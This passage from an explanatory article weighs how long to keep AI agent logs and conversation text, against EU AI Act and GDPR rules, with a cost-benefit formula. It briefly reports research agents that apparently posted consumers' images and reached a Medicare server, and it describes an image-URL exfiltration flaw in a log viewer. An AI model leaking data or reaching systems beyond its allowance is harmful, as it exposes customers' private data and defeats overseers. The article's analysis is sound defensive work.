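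Although the agents belonged to OpenAI's research environment, the images came from ordinary consumers. The shop would create the same risk if it copied customers' tickets into a test set and let an experimental agent use them. OpenAI has not published when the agents posted the images or when it found out, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. If the posting ended before the August safeguards, at least 25 days passed between the last post and the public notice.

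### When prompt logs leak

Logs of ordinary use can leak in simpler ways than training images. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone could open over the internet without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. The cause was a missing access control, not a misbehaving agent or a clever prompt. Wiz's discovery does not show that criminals had copied the logs.

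Even a well-protected log can leak data when someone reads it. The security vendor PromptArmor reported a flaw in the page where developers view logs of applications built on OpenAI's models. The attack hides private data in the address of an outside image, so loading the image leaks the data, as in the attack on ChatGPT's memory. According to PromptArmor, the attack works even if the application refuses to load the image, because the log viewer loads it when a developer opens the record, for example to investigate a suspicious conversation.

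PromptArmor says OpenAI closed its report as "Not applicable". The report demonstrated a weakness but documented no theft of customer data, so it gives no figure for any damage. To fix the weakness, a log viewer should show everything as plain text and never load outside content.

The DeepSeek incident is closer to the shop's situation than the one with OpenAI's escaped research agents, because DeepSeek's database held records from an ordinary chat service. A small company is also more likely to leave a log store open by mistake than to run a thousand agents on hacking tests.

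### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider of such a system to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for a company that uses the system. Other law, especially data-protection law, can change both periods.

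The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The shop's agent is probably not high-risk, since it handles late parcels, but an agent that decided who could buy on credit might be. The Next Web notes that European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach.

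By contrast, Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to hold only the personal data that its purpose requires, and only for as long as necessary. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. That right can cover the copies of Maria's complaint in the shop's traces and tests.

The two laws conflict less than they seem to. Article 12 requires logs of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, not a full copy of every conversation. Article 17 exempts data that the law requires a company to keep. A company with a high-risk system can therefore refuse to delete a required log entry during the mandatory period, but the exception does not cover extra text it recorded for convenience.

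Breach notification also depends on good records. Under Article 33, a company must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal-data breach and, where possible, say how many people it affects. Article 34 requires the company to inform those people when the risk to them is high, but allows a public notice instead if contacting each of them would take disproportionate effort. Under Article 11, a company need not keep identifying data solely to comply with the regulation. European law therefore allows the gap seen with the 53 images, in which a company protects people's identities and then cannot contact them.

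### How long to keep events and text

The shop could keep text for 14 days and metadata, such as spans without their text, for a year. If the metadata includes the event labels that Mishra and Sharad propose, which contain no message text, then a year after an attack the shop could still list the customers whose records the agent had read and notify them.

Those labels work only for systems the shop knows. The files on the Medicare server had no labels that OpenAI's software could use, so finding out that some held credentials required examining the content. If OpenAI had deleted all text after 14 days, it would have had little to examine on day 54. Keeping text for six months would have covered that delay but put far more conversations at risk.

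The shop can estimate whether a longer period is worth it. Let λ be the number of serious failures a year, *F*(*T*) the share of them that somebody notices within *T* days, and *V* the value of having the text for one investigation. Let *q* be the yearly chance that the text store leaks, *n* the number of conversations a day, and *c* the harm from each leaked conversation. Extending the period from *T*₁ to *T*₂ days pays if

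λ × [*F*(*T*₂) − *F*(*T*₁)] × *V* > *q* × *n* × (*T*₂ − *T*₁) × *c*.

A shop that handles 400 tickets a day stores 30,400 more conversations if it keeps them for 90 days instead of 14. If there is a 1% chance each year that the stored conversations leak, and each leaked conversation does ten dollars of harm, the extension costs about 3,000 dollars a year. Suppose the shop has one serious failure a year, with a 20% chance that someone notices it between day 14 and day 90. The extension is then worthwhile only if the text is worth more than about 15,000 dollars to that investigation. It probably is for the theft of a customer table but not for a mistaken refund, so the shop should keep the text longer only for runs that could do serious damage.

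Encrypting stored conversations reduces the privacy risk of keeping them. Each conversation in the encrypted text store gets its own key, which investigators can obtain only for a recorded incident. Deleting that key makes every copy of the conversation unreadable, including those in backups, which helps with erasure requests. A database left open to the public, like DeepSeek's, would have exposed only encrypted text if the keys were stored elsewhere.

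If investigators may open logged content only for a known incident, they cannot use it to discover new ones. OpenAI found the Medicare access by searching old runs for behaviour that nobody had reported. A company that seals its logs would have to run its detectors first, and could not search the logs again when it learned of a new kind of failure. It could let an isolated program decrypt and search the logs and release only alarms, but that program would need access to all the keys.

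Random sampling is the weakest of these designs for finding victims. If each of the 53 images came from a separate run and OpenAI had kept a random 1% of its runs, there would have been about a 41% chance of keeping even one of the 53 (1 − 0.99⁵³). A sample is good enough for estimating how often an agent makes common mistakes, such as refunding the wrong amount, but the shop cannot rely on it to identify which customers to contact.

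For an agent like the shop's, the evidence favours keeping a record of every action but much less of the text. The shop could keep the two-week limit for the text of routine runs and seal the text of high-risk runs for three months. However, the long delays in OpenAI's two best-documented incidents came from unread records and unconnected alerts. A company that stores more without assigning someone to read it increases the risk of a leak and may gain almost nothing.

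### The missing figures on delays and leaks

Choosing these periods well requires figures that companies rarely publish. For each incident, they would need to report when the action occurred, when the first alarm went off, when a person read that alarm, when the agent stopped and when those affected learned of it. They should also give the age of the oldest record that investigators used and say whether metadata alone would have been enough. With a few hundred such reports, researchers could estimate *F*(*T*) directly.

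Even then, the reports would leave out failures that nobody noticed, so the published delays would make monitoring look better than it is. Companies can correct for this by planting harmless failures in ordinary work, such as a refund to a test account against the shop's policy, and counting how many their staff find within a day, a month and six months.

Leak figures should include the number of trace stores in use as well as the number that leaked. A list of known leaks cannot show whether the yearly risk for one store is 1% or 0.01%. If 300 comparable stores ran for a year without a leak, the risk would probably be below 1%, by the same rule that applies to a clean attack test, provided that companies could detect such leaks. Reports should also give the age of the leaked conversations. If most were more than a month old, earlier deletion would have prevented much of the harm, but if most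 were from the past week, tighter access and encryption would help more than shorter retention.
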